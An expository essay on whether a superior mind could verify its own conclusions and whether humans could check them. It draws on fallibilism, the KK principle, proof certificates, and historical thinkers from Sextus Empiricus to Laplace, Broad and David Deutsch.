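# Whether a superior mind could verify its own conclusions, and whether humans could check them

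## What it would mean for a superior mind to verify a conclusion

A superior mind is a mind, actual or imagined, whose faculties far exceed human ones in range, capacity or accuracy. A faculty here is any source of belief, such as a sense, memory, intuition or inference. Theologians, philosophers and novelists have all imagined such minds, and the idea raises two problems for epistemology, the study of knowledge and the justification of belief. The first is whether a superior mind could establish that its own conclusions are right. The second is that humans who hear those conclusions might have no obvious way to tell whether to believe them.

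To verify a conclusion is to establish that it is right by something more than the reasoning that first produced it. An accountant verifies a total slightly by adding up the column again in the same order, and much more by comparing the total with the bank statement. A mind could be able enough to be right nearly always without having verified any of its conclusions.

### Superiority in degree and in kind

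The easiest way to imagine a superior mind is to speed up a human one. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, an essay on the prospect of greater-than-human intelligence, called the result "weak superhumanity". He pictured a prisoner locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Ten years of the prisoner's thought would take about five minutes of the masters' time, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life.

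The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar distinction in his book *Superintelligence*. The reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises his three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best at tasks that split into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence does intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice. Speed, numbers, bigger memory and greater accuracy are superiority in degree because they add to what humans already have, while a sense or a concept that humans lack is superiority in kind.

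A person with a pencil and enough paper and time can carry out the steps of any computation, but that is different from understanding what the steps amount to. A clerk could work through a trillion of them and arrive at a symbol that means nothing to him. A superior mind could therefore differ from ours in more than speed. Calculation also can't supply data that never came in through the senses, though instruments can convert some of it, as a bat detector turns ultrasound into clicks that people can hear. Philosophers also dispute whether some truths require concepts that humans can never form, a condition they call cognitive closure.

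The distinction between superiority in degree and in kind matters because people go wrong in different ways. *Fallibilism*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists overlooked evidence, poor senses, lapses of memory, fallacious reasoning, limited intelligence and inadequate concepts among the sources of human error. More memory and more care would reduce most of these, but would do much less for inadequate concepts, since a faster mind using the same concept would still make the same mistake. The distinction also affects what humans could check. If a mind is superior only in degree, a human could follow any single step of its reasoning but would run out of time to follow them all. If it is superior in kind, some steps might be beyond human understanding.

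### The conclusion, the faculty and the evidence

Suppose a doctor looks at an X-ray and concludes that a patient's wrist is broken. There are three things she might want to verify.

- **That the conclusion is true.** A second scan from another angle would help.
- **That the faculty behind it is reliable.** She could compare several hundred of her past readings with what surgeons later found.
- **That no relevant evidence is missing.** Perhaps the film belongs to a different patient.

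Success at one does not guarantee success at the others. A poor doctor can be right about this wrist when an excellent one is wrong. A doctor who reads films perfectly will still make mistakes if somebody swaps them without telling her.

A good track record also doesn't show which of a superior mind's conclusions are false. If the mind is right 99.9 per cent of the time, about ten of every ten thousand conclusions it announces will be false. Checking the conclusions one at a time would find these errors, but only where a separate check exists.

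A doctor can check her eyes against surgeons' findings, but a mind testing its most basic faculties may have nothing else to check them against. Its reasoning would then involve epistemic circularity, which is relying on a faculty to argue that the same faculty is reliable. Completeness of evidence, the condition that no relevant fact has been overlooked, is also hard to verify because nobody can list the facts they have not thought of.

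### Knowledge without certainty

Most epistemologists think that one can know something even when error is possible. This view is called fallibilism, a term that goes back to the nineteenth-century American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Fallibilists usually add that error is always possible, so there is room for rational doubt however good the evidence and however careful the thinker, even if nobody feels that doubt. Fallibilism does not imply that any given belief is false, only that no belief is conclusively guaranteed to be true.

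Sceptics object that if you know something, you cannot be mistaken about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two readings of this. It may mean that whatever anyone knows is true, which fallibilists accept, because a false belief was never knowledge. Or it may mean that people can know only what could not have been otherwise. The second reading is much harder to believe, because it seems possible to know that there are more than a thousand kangaroos in Australia, even though there might not have been.

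Valid logic is not enough to justify a conclusion, because the premises also need justification. A man who believes that he is a living, breathing Superman can validly infer that he is alive, but his justification is poor because he has no decent reason to accept the premise. Even if a superior mind never made an error of logic, any doubt about its premises would still apply to the conclusions it drew from them.

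Mathematics needs separate treatment. On the usual definition, knowledge is fallible when the belief could have been false on the same evidence. But 2 + 2 = 4 could not have been false on any evidence, so by this definition even a lucky guesser believes it infallibly. One repair, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008) sets out, uses probability. Write P(p|j) for the probability of a belief p given its justification j. Someone who knows p on the basis of j knows it fallibly when

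P(p|j) < 1.

If a method of forming beliefs gives true results 90 per cent of the time, then on a rough measure its next result has a 0.9 probability of being true, even if that result is a correctly deduced theorem. A superior mind could be fallible in arithmetic in this sense, because its method could produce falsehoods even though a theorem cannot be false.

Certainty is stronger than knowledge because it leaves no possibility of error. In the same notation, it requires P(p|j) = 1. But j must then also have a probability of 1, and so must whatever supports j. This regress stops only if some beliefs have a probability of 1 without support from other beliefs, and it is hard to see how they could.

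How sure someone feels about a belief is separate from the belief's standing. In *Certainty*, Moon gives the example of Fred, who is sure that all vaccines are dangerous but may have no good evidence for it. Someone might also hold a belief that has the highest possible standing without realizing that it does. So a superior mind's confidence in a conclusion would be weak evidence of the conclusion's standing unless humans already knew something about how well the mind's confidence tracks the truth.

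A mind can be the best reasoner around without its conclusions being certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if "certain" meant "as well justified as any belief that anyone actually holds", the least bad guess would count as certain in a universe of near-total ignorance. A superior mind's case for a conclusion might be far better than any human's and still not be very good.

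### Why knowing is different from being able to show it

A student wonders whether she passed an exam. She studied hard, concentrated and did well in similar exams before. If she did pass, a fallibilist can say that she knows it. But while she is still wondering, she can work out only that her belief is knowledge if it is true, and whether it is true is what she was wondering. A superior mind with fallible evidence is in the same position, although it is more likely to be right.

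Alston, in *Level-Confusions in Epistemology*, argued that philosophers often confuse knowing something with knowing that one knows it. His dog knows that a walk is coming because it sees him take out the chain, though it has no concept of evidence and could not defend its belief. Similarly, food will nourish a person only if it isn't made of cardboard, but the person doesn't have to be able to prove that it isn't. In the same way, he thought, a belief can be justified because it arose in the right way, even if the believer cannot show that it did. Showing that one has justification is an activity, and it is much more demanding than simply being in the state of having it.

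Some philosophers disagree because they accept the KK principle, which holds that anyone who knows something also knows, or is at least in a position to know, that they know it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle*, the principle appeals naturally to philosophers who think reflection alone can reveal whether a belief qualifies as knowledge. Reliabilists, who think a true belief is knowledge if a reliable process produced it, tend to reject the principle because a process can be reliable even if the believer has no idea that it is.

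The logician Jaakko Hintikka defended the principle for one strong concept of knowledge, which requires conclusive evidence. Evidence is conclusive if no further inquiry could ever give you a reason to drop the belief. If your evidence left open that you do not know, further inquiry might reveal that you do not. That would be a reason to drop the belief, so the evidence would not be conclusive. A mind that knew things in this sense would therefore know that it knew them. But Hintikka acknowledged that this standard looks unrealistically high, and he worried that it would bring inquiry to a stop.

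Timothy Williamson's argument against the principle starts from something homely. A person feels freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. All morning she attends closely to how she feels, but she cannot notice any change over a single millisecond. Williamson then reasons as follows:

1. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, her belief could not easily have been false. So she still feels cold a millisecond later, when her situation is almost exactly the same.
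2. Suppose that whenever she feels cold, she knows it.
3. Then whenever she feels cold, she also feels cold a millisecond later.
4. Apply this again and again from dawn, and she feels cold at noon, which is false.

The supposition in step 2 must be false, so at some moment she feels cold without knowing it. People can also gain or lose knowledge gradually, so by parallel reasoning there are moments when someone knows something but is in no position to know that they know it.

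A superior mind might notice much smaller changes, but the argument would still apply, with a shorter interval, as long as some differences were too small for it to detect. The weak point is step 1. Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh describe a man drinking pure water beside a woman who has just won the lottery and who would have poisoned the water had she lost. His belief that the water is pure could easily have been false, yet he seems to know it. If they are right, knowledge does not need the safety margin that Williamson assumes, and this argument does not refute the principle.

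Even a mind that always knew when it knew something would still have to show others that it was right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* distinguishes epistemic showing, which requires a good argument with justified premises, from dialectical showing, which requires an argument that the listener accepts as sound. A superior mind could fail to convince any human with a flawless demonstration because nobody could assess the premises, and it could convince everyone with a bad one.

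### Understanding, checking and trusting

Suppose a superior mind says that 8,051 is composite, meaning it is the product of two smaller whole numbers. A person could relate to this conclusion in three ways.

She might understand why 8,051 is composite. It equals 8,100 − 49, which is 90² − 7². A difference of two squares a² − b² always equals (a − b) × (a + b), so 8,051 is 83 × 97. She can then use the idea on other numbers. For example, 9,991 is 100² − 3², so it equals 97 × 103.

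Or she might check the result without understanding how anyone found it. If the mind tells her that 83 and 97 are factors of 8,051, she can multiply them to confirm it. Information that lets a weaker reasoner confirm an answer in this way is called a certificate. The check doesn't depend on the mind's reliability, because the product would be the same if the factors had come from a liar or a random guess.

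Or she might defer to the mind, adopting its conclusion because the mind holds it, without checking the grounds. She then depends entirely on the mind. Alston wrote of ordinary testimony, "My access to p is through your access." He concluded that I have justification for accepting your claim only if I have justification for thinking that you have justification for it.

That demands more of the human than of the superior mind. The mind, like the dog, may know things without any view about its own reliability, but a person who defers to it seems to need a view about whether it is reliable. Alston's examples conflict on this point, however. He also suggested that a man who unthinkingly and correctly assumes that his local newspaper is reliable can learn the local news from it. Perhaps the reader has knowledge that he could not defend. If so, a human could learn from a superior mind in the same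 way, but would have trouble telling it from an impostor.

In practice people mix these relations. Someone who uses a calculator to check the mind's answer to 83 times 97 is also trusting the calculator. How much humans can understand or check will depend on the epistemic gap, the difference between what the superior mind can find out or understand and what humans can.

### Three sample conclusions

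Suppose the mind announces that a number several hundred digits long is composite, that an ocean current will behave in a certain way in fifty years, and that a disputed moral claim is true.

The claim about the number looks the easiest to verify, because arithmetic settles it and no undiscovered fact about the world could overturn it. The mind could still have miscalculated, but if it supplies two factors, anyone can multiply them to check.

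For the forecast, outside evidence matters a great deal. *Empiricism, Epistemology and the Gettier Problem* (2026) notes that inductive support, the kind observations give a scientific theory, cannot provide absolute assurance of claims that might have been false. One overlooked influence could make an otherwise excellent prediction wrong. The forecast can be checked against the outcome only after fifty years, which may be too late for anyone who has to act on it.

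The moral claim cannot be checked by multiplying numbers or waiting for a date. People who agree on all the ordinary facts of a case can still disagree about what is right and about what would count as evidence. Some philosophers doubt that moral claims are true or false at all. If they are neither, there was no moral truth for the superior mind to find.

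## Earlier thinkers on minds with more senses or better reason

Writers have been imagining minds better than ours for nearly two thousand years, and have argued over whether such a mind would discover more than humans can and whether it would be any more certain of what it discovered. Nearly all of them thought it would discover more. They agreed much less about certainty, and some of the most gifted minds they invented make elementary mistakes.

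### More senses

An apple seems smooth, fragrant, sweet and yellow, but it may have other qualities that nobody can perceive. This thought comes from Sextus Empiricus, a Greek sceptic who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus*, probably lived in the second or third century CE. He was a Pyrrhonian, which meant that he looked for an equally good argument on the other side of any question until he suspended judgment about it. In the first book of his *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, which Mary Mills Patrick translated in *Sextus Empiricus and Greek Scepticism*, he said that nobody knows which of these is true:

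- The apple has exactly the qualities that people perceive.
- It has only one quality, which appears different to different sense organs, much as the same breath sounds different in a flute and in panpipes.
- It has more qualities than people perceive, and humans lack the organs for the rest.

To make the last possibility believable, Sextus imagined a man who could touch, smell and taste but had never been able to see or hear. The man would assume that nothing visible or audible exists. Humans may be making the same mistake about whatever a sixth sense would detect.

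Sextus expected the reply that nature has fitted our senses to the things there are to perceive. He answered that philosophers could not agree on whether nature exists. They would not trust an uneducated man to settle the question, and a philosopher who tried would be taking a side. His answer is too hasty, because people who disagree about nature in general can still have good evidence about how eyes and ears work. A better answer today is that natural selection favours senses that help an animal survive and reproduce, and it would be surprising if those senses detected everything there is to perceive.

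Sextus was right that humans can't rule out further qualities in the apple, though he gave no reason to think there are any. The apple may also have only one quality, which each sense organ makes appear different. In that case, a creature with ten senses would have ten appearances of that quality and still not know what it was.

More senses could also mean more conflicts between them. A painting looks as if it has hollows and bumps, but it feels flat. Sextus argued that anyone who prefers one appearance to another needs a criterion for choosing, that the criterion needs a proof, and that the proof needs a criterion. He was writing about people whose impressions differ because some are ill, asleep or drunk, but a creature with extra senses would have the same problem when those senses conflicted. He also mocked philosophers who thought their own judgment deserved preference, since they were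 parties to the disagreement, as a superior mind would be. Such a mind might have far more evidence than we do and still be unable to establish what an object is really like.

According to EBSCO's *Apology for Raymond Sebond by Michel de Montaigne*, Montaigne apparently began the essay in 1575, while he was studying Sextus in a recent Latin translation. In it he borrowed Sextus's example of the apple and added that a creature with a missing sense could not discover the lack by examining itself, because one sense cannot reveal another. He had met a gentleman, blind from birth or from very early on, who took his godchild in his arms and admired its pretty face. The man rode to the hunt, played tennis, and fired a gun at random, happily accepting what his people told him about where the shot had gone. But Socrates, in Plato's *Charmides*, had doubted that someone without a skill can tell who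 has it. Montaigne thought that blind people who wish they could see have learned from the sighted that they lack something, so if all humans lacked a sense, they would have nobody to tell them.

Montaigne's other examples suggest that humans can still find clues to a sense they lack. He suspected that senses were missing because he could not explain why magnets attract iron, how cocks know the hour at midnight, or why chickens fear a sparrowhawk but not a goose before they have encountered either. Humans have no known magnetic sense, but they noticed magnetism because they could see iron move, and a compass needle shows them the direction of a magnetic field. A missing sense would leave no clue only if the things it detects had no effect on anything the other senses detect.

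Montaigne connected the number of senses with certainty much more directly than Sextus had. Humans have formed their idea of truth from the agreement of five senses, he wrote, but perhaps a certain discovery of it would take eight or ten. A rough calculation shows how much difference this could make. Take a yes-or-no question to which both answers are equally likely at the start, and let each sense be right nine times out of ten, independently of the others. If *n* senses all give the same answer, the odds that it is right are

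9ⁿ to 1.

With five senses the odds are 59,049 to 1, and with eight they are about 43 million to 1. No number of senses would reduce the chance of error to zero, and a creature with ten could still wonder whether it needed more. The calculation also fails if something can mislead all the senses together. Montaigne gave an example when he compared waking life to a dream, since a dreamer may see, hear and touch the same imaginary dog.

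Montaigne also noticed that a good reason for a belief does not always settle the mind. A philosopher hung from the top of Notre-Dame in an iron cage would be terrified even though he knew he could not fall.

John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), agreed that other creatures may have senses we lack. He compared denying such senses because we have no idea of them to a blind man denying colours for the same reason. But he wrote more about sharper versions of the senses we already have. He thought that if we could see the tiny parts of hemlock, opium and the human body as well as a watchmaker sees the parts of a watch, we could tell without testing them that hemlock kills and opium causes sleep. A mind with such eyes could deduce what we only generalise from past cases, and so would be much more certain of it.

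Sharper eyes would not be enough for this, however. The watchmaker also has to know how one wheel pushes another. Locke admitted he could find no necessary connection behind the rules by which bodies pass on motion or the way their parts hold together. A mind that saw smaller parts would know what there was to explain, but it would still have to learn the laws from experience, as we do.

Locke also thought that sharp senses could be a nuisance. A man with "microscopical eyes" might see the fine structure of a clock's spring but be unable to read the time, because he could not see the hand and the dial together, and he might not find his way to market. Locke doubted that such a man could talk to other people about colours, since everything would look so different to him. He therefore guessed, while calling it an extravagant conjecture, that one advantage spirits have over us is that they can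 reshape their sense organs to suit whatever they want to examine. Such a spirit could switch to human eyesight to discuss something with humans. A mind stuck with microscopic vision would share few observations with anyone who wanted to check what it said.

The two travellers in Voltaire's *Micromegas*, a comic tale usually dated to 1752, have far more senses than humans. The secretary of the academy of Saturn has 72 and complains that this is too few. Micromegas, who comes from a planet of the star Sirius, has almost 1,000, but he still feels a vague worry that there are more perfect beings than himself, and on his travels he has met some. Both know about more things than humans do. The Saturnian counts 300 essential properties of matter, and Micromegas has 39 primary colours at home.

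The many senses of Voltaire's Saturnian do not make him careful. On reaching Earth he feels around for inhabitants, finds none and concludes that the planet is empty. Then he sees a whale through a microscope and decides that only whales live there. When he finally sees humans, he wrongly thinks that they are mating, and because he cannot hear them he assumes that they cannot speak. Micromegas objects to the first inference by pointing out that the Saturnian cannot see certain faint stars either, though they exist. The mistake is to treat "I did not perceive it" as "it is not there". Extra senses make that inference safer in some cases, because a creature that has them misses less, but they don't make it valid and might even encourage it.

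The humans do better than the giants expect. One of them sights the Saturnian from two places with a quadrant, an instrument for measuring angles, and announces correctly that he is a thousand fathoms tall, or 6,000 feet. The method needs only the two angles, α from the farther place and β from the nearer, and the distance *d* between the places:

height = *d* ÷ (cot α − cot β).

If the places are 3,000 feet apart and the angles are about 33.7° and 45°, the cotangents are 1.5 and 1, and the Saturnian's height is 3,000 ÷ 0.5 = 6,000 feet. The Saturnian is astonished, because he can see the man only through a microscope and still does not know the man's height. The humans all give the same answer when the travellers ask about the distance to the moon or the weight of air, but they all give different answers when Micromegas asks what the soul is.

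Before leaving, Micromegas gives the humans a book said to explain the point of everything. The secretary of the Paris academy opens it and finds blank pages. The obvious reading is that the giant had no final answers, but he had promised to write very small for them, so the writing may have been too small for the secretary to see.

Voltaire's story shows that the number of a creature's senses is separate from the quality of its inferences. Sextus and Montaigne had paid much more attention to the senses. Voltaire was writing satire and could make his giants as foolish as he liked, so the story doesn't prove that a mind with 1,000 senses would remain in doubt.

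### Reason without steps

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas described angels as minds without bodies, superior to humans in understanding rather than in their senses. In *Of The Mode Of Angelic Knowledge*, a part of his *Summa Theologiae*, he wrote that humans must learn by moving from one known thing to another because their intellectual light is weak. An angel that knows a principle sees everything that follows from it at once, without reasoning. People can do this in very easy cases, such as when they hear that a field is square and immediately see that it has four corners.

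An angel can still understand a syllogism, a formal argument from premises to a conclusion, although it learns nothing new by working through one. So it could presumably write out the steps for humans, even though it doesn't need them itself.

In *Of The Medium Of The Angelic Knowledge*, Aquinas said that angels know things through "species", meaning likenesses of things in the mind, and that higher angels need fewer of them because each one covers more. Similarly, someone who knows that the angles of any figure with *n* straight sides add up to (*n* − 2) × 180° doesn't need to memorise separate totals for triangles, four-sided figures and pentagons.

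Aquinas considered the objection that general knowledge is vague. If all you know about a man is that he is an animal, you don't know much about him. He replied that the objection confuses knowing only what is general about a thing with using one general idea to know many things in detail. The rule about angles supports him, because it gives an exact total for every figure. It is harder to say whether one idea could give detailed knowledge of horses, rivers and everything else in nature. Aquinas thought it could in the best created minds, because they are most like God, who knows all things through a single essence. A reader who doesn't share that theology has much less reason to believe it.

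Aquinas argued that angels make no mistakes about the natural properties of things. In his account, people go wrong about what a thing is when they combine ideas badly, for example by defining a creature as a four-footed flying beast when no such animal exists. An angel grasps what a thing is without combining ideas, and a simple nature is either grasped correctly or missed altogether. An angel can still be ignorant of what God has not revealed to it.

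Aquinas held that demons, which are fallen angels, are never deceived about natural properties but can be wrong when God has arranged something that does not follow from the nature of what they see. A demon that sees a dead man may suppose that he will not rise again, and a demon that saw Christ might judge that he was not God. The demon knows all it needs to about corpses in general, but it wrongly assumes that nothing else is involved. Good angels avoid this error because their will is different, and they refrain from judging such things except under God's ordinance.

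This part of Aquinas's account is the easiest to accept without his theology. The resurrection could be replaced by any influence that a mind has never come across, and the mind would still be in the same position as the doctor whose X-rays somebody swapped. Being cleverer would not help it much. Being more cautious might, but a mind that withheld judgment whenever an unknown influence was possible would withhold it almost always. For Aquinas, the good angels avoid this problem because they accept God's guidance about where to be careful.

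The claim that angels are never wrong about nature is less well supported. It depends on where their ideas come from. Aquinas held that humans draw their ideas from things, whereas God gives angels theirs along with their nature. If God supplies accurate ideas, the angels will have accurate knowledge. But an angel would have only those ideas to use in checking whether they were accurate. Descartes later met a similar difficulty, known as the Cartesian circle, when he used clear reasoning to prove the existence of a God who guarantees clear reasoning.

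Locke also wrote about angels, but more tentatively. He thought that humans have intuitive knowledge when they see directly that two ideas agree or disagree, as they see that white is not black. Most other truths need a demonstration, which is a chain of such intuitions, and people can lose track of a long one. Locke guessed that angels know intuitively thousands of things that escape us or we can only grope after.

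It is easy to see why this would be an advantage. If each step of a proof has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, then a proof with a hundred steps has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no error:

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905.

For a thousand steps the figure is about 37 per cent. A mind that saw the conclusion directly would avoid these accumulated risks. But direct insight can also be wrong, and if an angel's were right only 80 per cent of the time, the angel would do worse than a careful human with a hundred-step proof. Locke held that intuition gives the highest certainty, because anyone who has the ideas clearly in mind cannot doubt how they compare. That may be true of black and white, but it doesn't follow that it would be true of the thousands of harder things angels are supposed to see. Descartes had even raised the possibility that something humans find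 perfectly certain might appear false to God or an angel.

Locke also said that intuitive knowledge neither needs a proof nor can have one. This makes it hard for a mind to verify what it knows by intuition. With a long proof, it can go back over the steps or try to reach the result by another route, but if it has only the insight, it can only look at it again.

Immanuel Kant thought that human understanding has a limit that no increase in power would remove. In §77 of the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), he called our understanding "discursive", meaning that it works with general concepts and depends on the senses to supply particular cases. The concept of a leaf, for example, doesn't determine the shape of a particular leaf. He contrasted this with an "intuitive" understanding that would start from a whole and grasp all its parts through it. Such a mind would not find it accidental that the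 parts fit together as they do.

Kant introduced the contrast to explain a puzzle about living things. Humans explain a whole by its parts, as they explain a clock by its wheels. But in a tree, the parts also seem to depend on the whole, since the leaves feed the trunk and the trunk supports the leaves. Kant held that humans can make sense of this only by thinking of the tree as if somebody had designed it for a purpose. An intuitive understanding might see why the parts belong together without assuming a purpose.

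In the preceding section, Kant said that an understanding of this kind would have only actual objects, so it would not distinguish what is possible from what is real. It could hardly apply a concept to the wrong thing if its thinking never started from separate concepts, but it is free from this error by definition. Kant said only that the idea of such a mind contains no contradiction, and that comparing our understanding with it shows that ours is one kind among others. He did not claim that such a mind exists, or even that he could prove it possible. The comparison is a good way of showing that we might have a limit, but it gives no reason to think that any actual superior mind would be without it.

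Kant was much bolder about minds that are superior only in degree. He claimed that no finite reason similar in quality to ours, however far it surpassed ours, could hope to understand how purely mechanical causes produce even a blade of grass. Sixty-nine years later, Charles Darwin published a theory of how natural selection can produce parts that look designed for a purpose. Kant's defenders can say that Darwin's explanation was not mechanical in Kant's strict sense, because natural selection already assumes living things that reproduce. Even so, humans went a long way towards explaining something that Kant had thought even far better minds could not understand.

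### Complete information

In his *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows, at a single instant, all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it, and that can do the necessary calculations. It would need neither new senses nor a new kind of understanding. One formula would give it the movements of the largest bodies and of the lightest atom. Nothing would be uncertain for it, and it would see the future and the past as if they were present.

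Laplace thought people need probability because they know only some of the causes of events, not because events are uncertain in themselves. He took astronomy as his model, because there people already did a little of what the intelligence he imagined would do for everything. He cited the return of Halley's comet, which the mathematician Alexis Clairaut had predicted by calculating how Jupiter and Saturn would delay it.

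Halley's Comet passed closest to the sun in March 1759, about a month before the date Clairaut had predicted. Clairaut had allowed for an error of about that size and had warned that unknown forces might disturb the comet, perhaps from a planet too far away for anyone ever to see. Astronomers later discovered Uranus and Neptune. Laplace stipulated that his imagined intelligence knows all the forces and all the positions. Its certainty about the future therefore comes from certainty about the present, and Laplace did not explain how it could get that certainty.

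A mind that fell slightly short of the ideal might also do much worse, because small errors grow quickly in some systems, such as the weather. A one-millimetre error that doubled every day would be more than a kilometre after twenty days. Laplace also assumed that the present state of the world fixes every later one. On the standard reading of quantum mechanics it doesn't, so even perfect knowledge of the present would leave the mind with probabilities.

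In his 1872 lecture *On the Limits of Our Knowledge of Nature*, the Berlin physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond agreed that the intelligence Laplace imagined could use its equations to find out who the Man in the Iron Mask was, or when England would burn its last piece of coal. But he thought it could never understand two things. One was the nature of matter and force. The equations describe how atoms move but not what an atom is, and du Bois-Reymond thought that every attempt to say what it is ended in contradictions.

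Du Bois-Reymond thought that Laplace's intelligence could not explain consciousness either. It could know the position and motion of every atom in a person's brain, and it might learn which motions accompany the pleasure of hearing music. It still would not understand why the motions of atoms come with pleasure or the smell of a rose, when they might have occurred with no feeling at all. Du Bois-Reymond believed that human scientists differ from this intelligence only in degree, so they could not explain anything that it could not. He ended with the Latin word *ignorabimus*, "we shall not know".

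The argument does not make the intelligence any less certain of what it knows, but the intelligence could be right about every atom and still be unable to explain a headache. This is fairly convincing as a claim about Laplace's equations, because a list of positions and speeds does not include feelings. Locke had already made a similar claim, that there is no conceivable connection between the push of a body and the perception of a colour or a smell. But du Bois-Reymond went from "nobody can conceive of a connection" to "nobody ever will", and Kant's claim about the blade of grass shows why that step is risky.

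The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad made a narrower claim in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925). He imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical skill that could perceive the structure of atoms as easily as we see haystacks. For the sake of argument, he also assumed that chemistry is mechanical, so that the behaviour of compounds follows from the structure of their atoms. The archangel could then work out what ammonia must be like before anyone had made any. It could also predict that ammonia would cause certain changes in the lining of a human nose and the nerves behind it, but not that these changes would come with a smell, let alone ammonia's particular smell.

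Broad's archangel, unlike du Bois-Reymond's scientists, need not remain ignorant. Broad said it could learn about the smell of ammonia by being told about it or by smelling it. It could then look for laws connecting states of the nose and brain with smells, and use them to predict later cases. But it would be relying on observed regularities, so its evidence for these laws would be fallible in the same way as a human scientist's evidence for any other law.

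Some philosophers reply that the archangel may lack a concept without missing a fact. Someone who had never come across the word "water" could know everything about H₂O and still be unable to deduce any statement that uses the word. Similarly, the archangel may already know about the smell, but describe it in terms of nerves. If so, Broad has shown only that complete physical information does not supply every way of thinking about the world, which is less than he intended. But Broad's supporters can answer that someone who smells ammonia for the first time seems to learn more than a new word.

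On either view, the archangel might not seem ignorant to an observer. If human speech has purely physical causes, the archangel could predict exactly what people will say when someone opens a bottle of ammonia, and it could use the word "smell" correctly in every conversation, rather like Montaigne's blind gentleman admiring the child's face. To find out what people were talking about, it would have to smell the ammonia itself or rely on what humans told it.

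## Whether a superior mind could reach conclusions closed to humans

Broad's archangel lacked something that humans have. People more often worry about the opposite case, in which a superior mind knows something that humans could never find out or even understand. Montaigne and Locke thought mainly about the limits of the human senses. But humans might also have all the evidence they need and be unable to combine it into a conclusion, or they might lack the concepts to interpret it.

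### Putting the evidence together

Imagine a lamp wired to 20 switches. Somebody sets each switch up or down by tossing a coin, and the lamp comes on when an odd number of switches are up. A woman who can see 19 of the switches, but not the lamp, has no idea whether it is on. If 11 of the 19 are up, the lamp is on if the last switch is down and off if it is up, and these are equally likely. In the notation of probability,

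P(on | any 19 switches) = ½, but P(on | all 20 switches) = 0 or 1.

Partial evidence is usually useful. A detective with 19 clues out of 20 generally has a good idea who did it. But knowing the positions of 19 of the lamp's 20 switches is no more useful than knowing none. Someone who studied the switches separately would conclude that they have nothing to do with the lamp, because it is on half the time whether any given switch is up or down. So it seems that a mind that could take in all 20 at once could notice a connection that a mind limited to seven at a time never could.

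But the woman can take the switches one at a time. She walks along the row with the word "even" in mind, changing it to "odd" or back again at each switch that is up. At the end she knows whether the lamp is on, having remembered only one word at a time. The same method would work for 20 million switches, though at one a second she would need about 231 days without a break.

Other rules require more memory. Suppose the lamp comes on only when the second half of the row repeats the pattern of the first half, and she can walk along the row only once. With 20 switches she can manage the ten settings she must remember, but with a thousand she must remember 500 and will need a notebook.

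She is in more trouble if she doesn't know the rule. Suppose that only some of the switches matter, and the lamp comes on when an odd number of those are up. Each switch either matters or doesn't, so there are

2²⁰ = 1,048,576

candidate rules. If she spent a minute on each, she would need about two years to go through them. Yet if a superior mind told her which switches matter, she could test its claim in a few minutes. A wrong rule disagrees with the lamp on exactly half of all possible settings, so it has only about one chance in a thousand of passing ten random tests.

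She could also find the rule without the superior mind, by using a better method than testing the million candidates one by one. If she is allowed to touch the switches, she can flip them one at a time and write down which flips change the lamp, and after 20 flips she has the rule. If she can only watch, each observation gives her an equation, and slightly more than 20 observations are usually enough to solve for the switches that matter.

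If the lamp also sometimes goes on or off by chance, some of the equations will be false, and mathematicians know of no quick general way to find the rule when there are many hundreds of switches. A superior mind might have one. Humans could still test its answer, because the right rule would predict the lamp correctly perhaps nine times in ten and a wrong one only about half the time. In this example, a superior mind has little advantage in taking in the evidence but possibly a very large one in finding the rule.

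### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch thinks humans are "universal explainers", able to explain anything that can be explained. If he is right, a superior mind could differ from ours only in speed and memory. The online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* opens with a passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* in which he answers the astrophysicist Martin Rees. Rees had speculated that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's.

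Deutsch replied that this could mean two things. Our brains may be too slow or have too little memory, in which case computers can help us, as pencil and paper have for centuries. Or we may lack something that no amount of automation could supply. Deutsch thought the second possibility amounts to saying that part of the world has no explanation, and that anyone who accepts it might as well go back to believing in Persephone, the goddess whose visits to the underworld were supposed to cause winter.

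The reply about speed and memory relies on the universality of computation, which Deutsch described in an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012). A general-purpose computer can imitate any physical object to any level of detail, given enough time and memory. If a superior mind is a physical object, a computer could imitate it, and so could a person with enough time and paper.

Deutsch also thinks that no way of creating knowledge is more powerful than the human one. In the podcast interview *David Deutsch* (Naval, 2023), he was asked how human thought differs from evolution. He replied that the bombardier beetle's ability to squirt boiling water at its enemies could evolve gradually, because warm water already works better than cold. No species has evolved to make campfires, because half a campfire is useless. People can imagine the finished fire and then work out how to build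 it. Deutsch does not believe that anything could surpass human thought the way human thought surpasses evolution. He added that being able to solve our problems doesn't mean we will.

One objection is that real people have limited time and memory. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) compares Deutsch's claim to saying that all general-purpose computers are equally capable. A 1980s home computer could in principle run almost any modern program, but in practice it would immediately run out of memory. One of Deutsch's defenders in the online discussion replied that people can make more memory whenever they need it.

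Humans could in principle check a proof with a quadrillion easy steps, but one person checking a step a second would take about 32 million years. Ten million people working without sleep could finish in just over three years, but each would see only a ten-millionth of the proof. Deutsch can call such a proof open to humans because time is the only obstacle, but no one could understand the whole of it within a lifetime.

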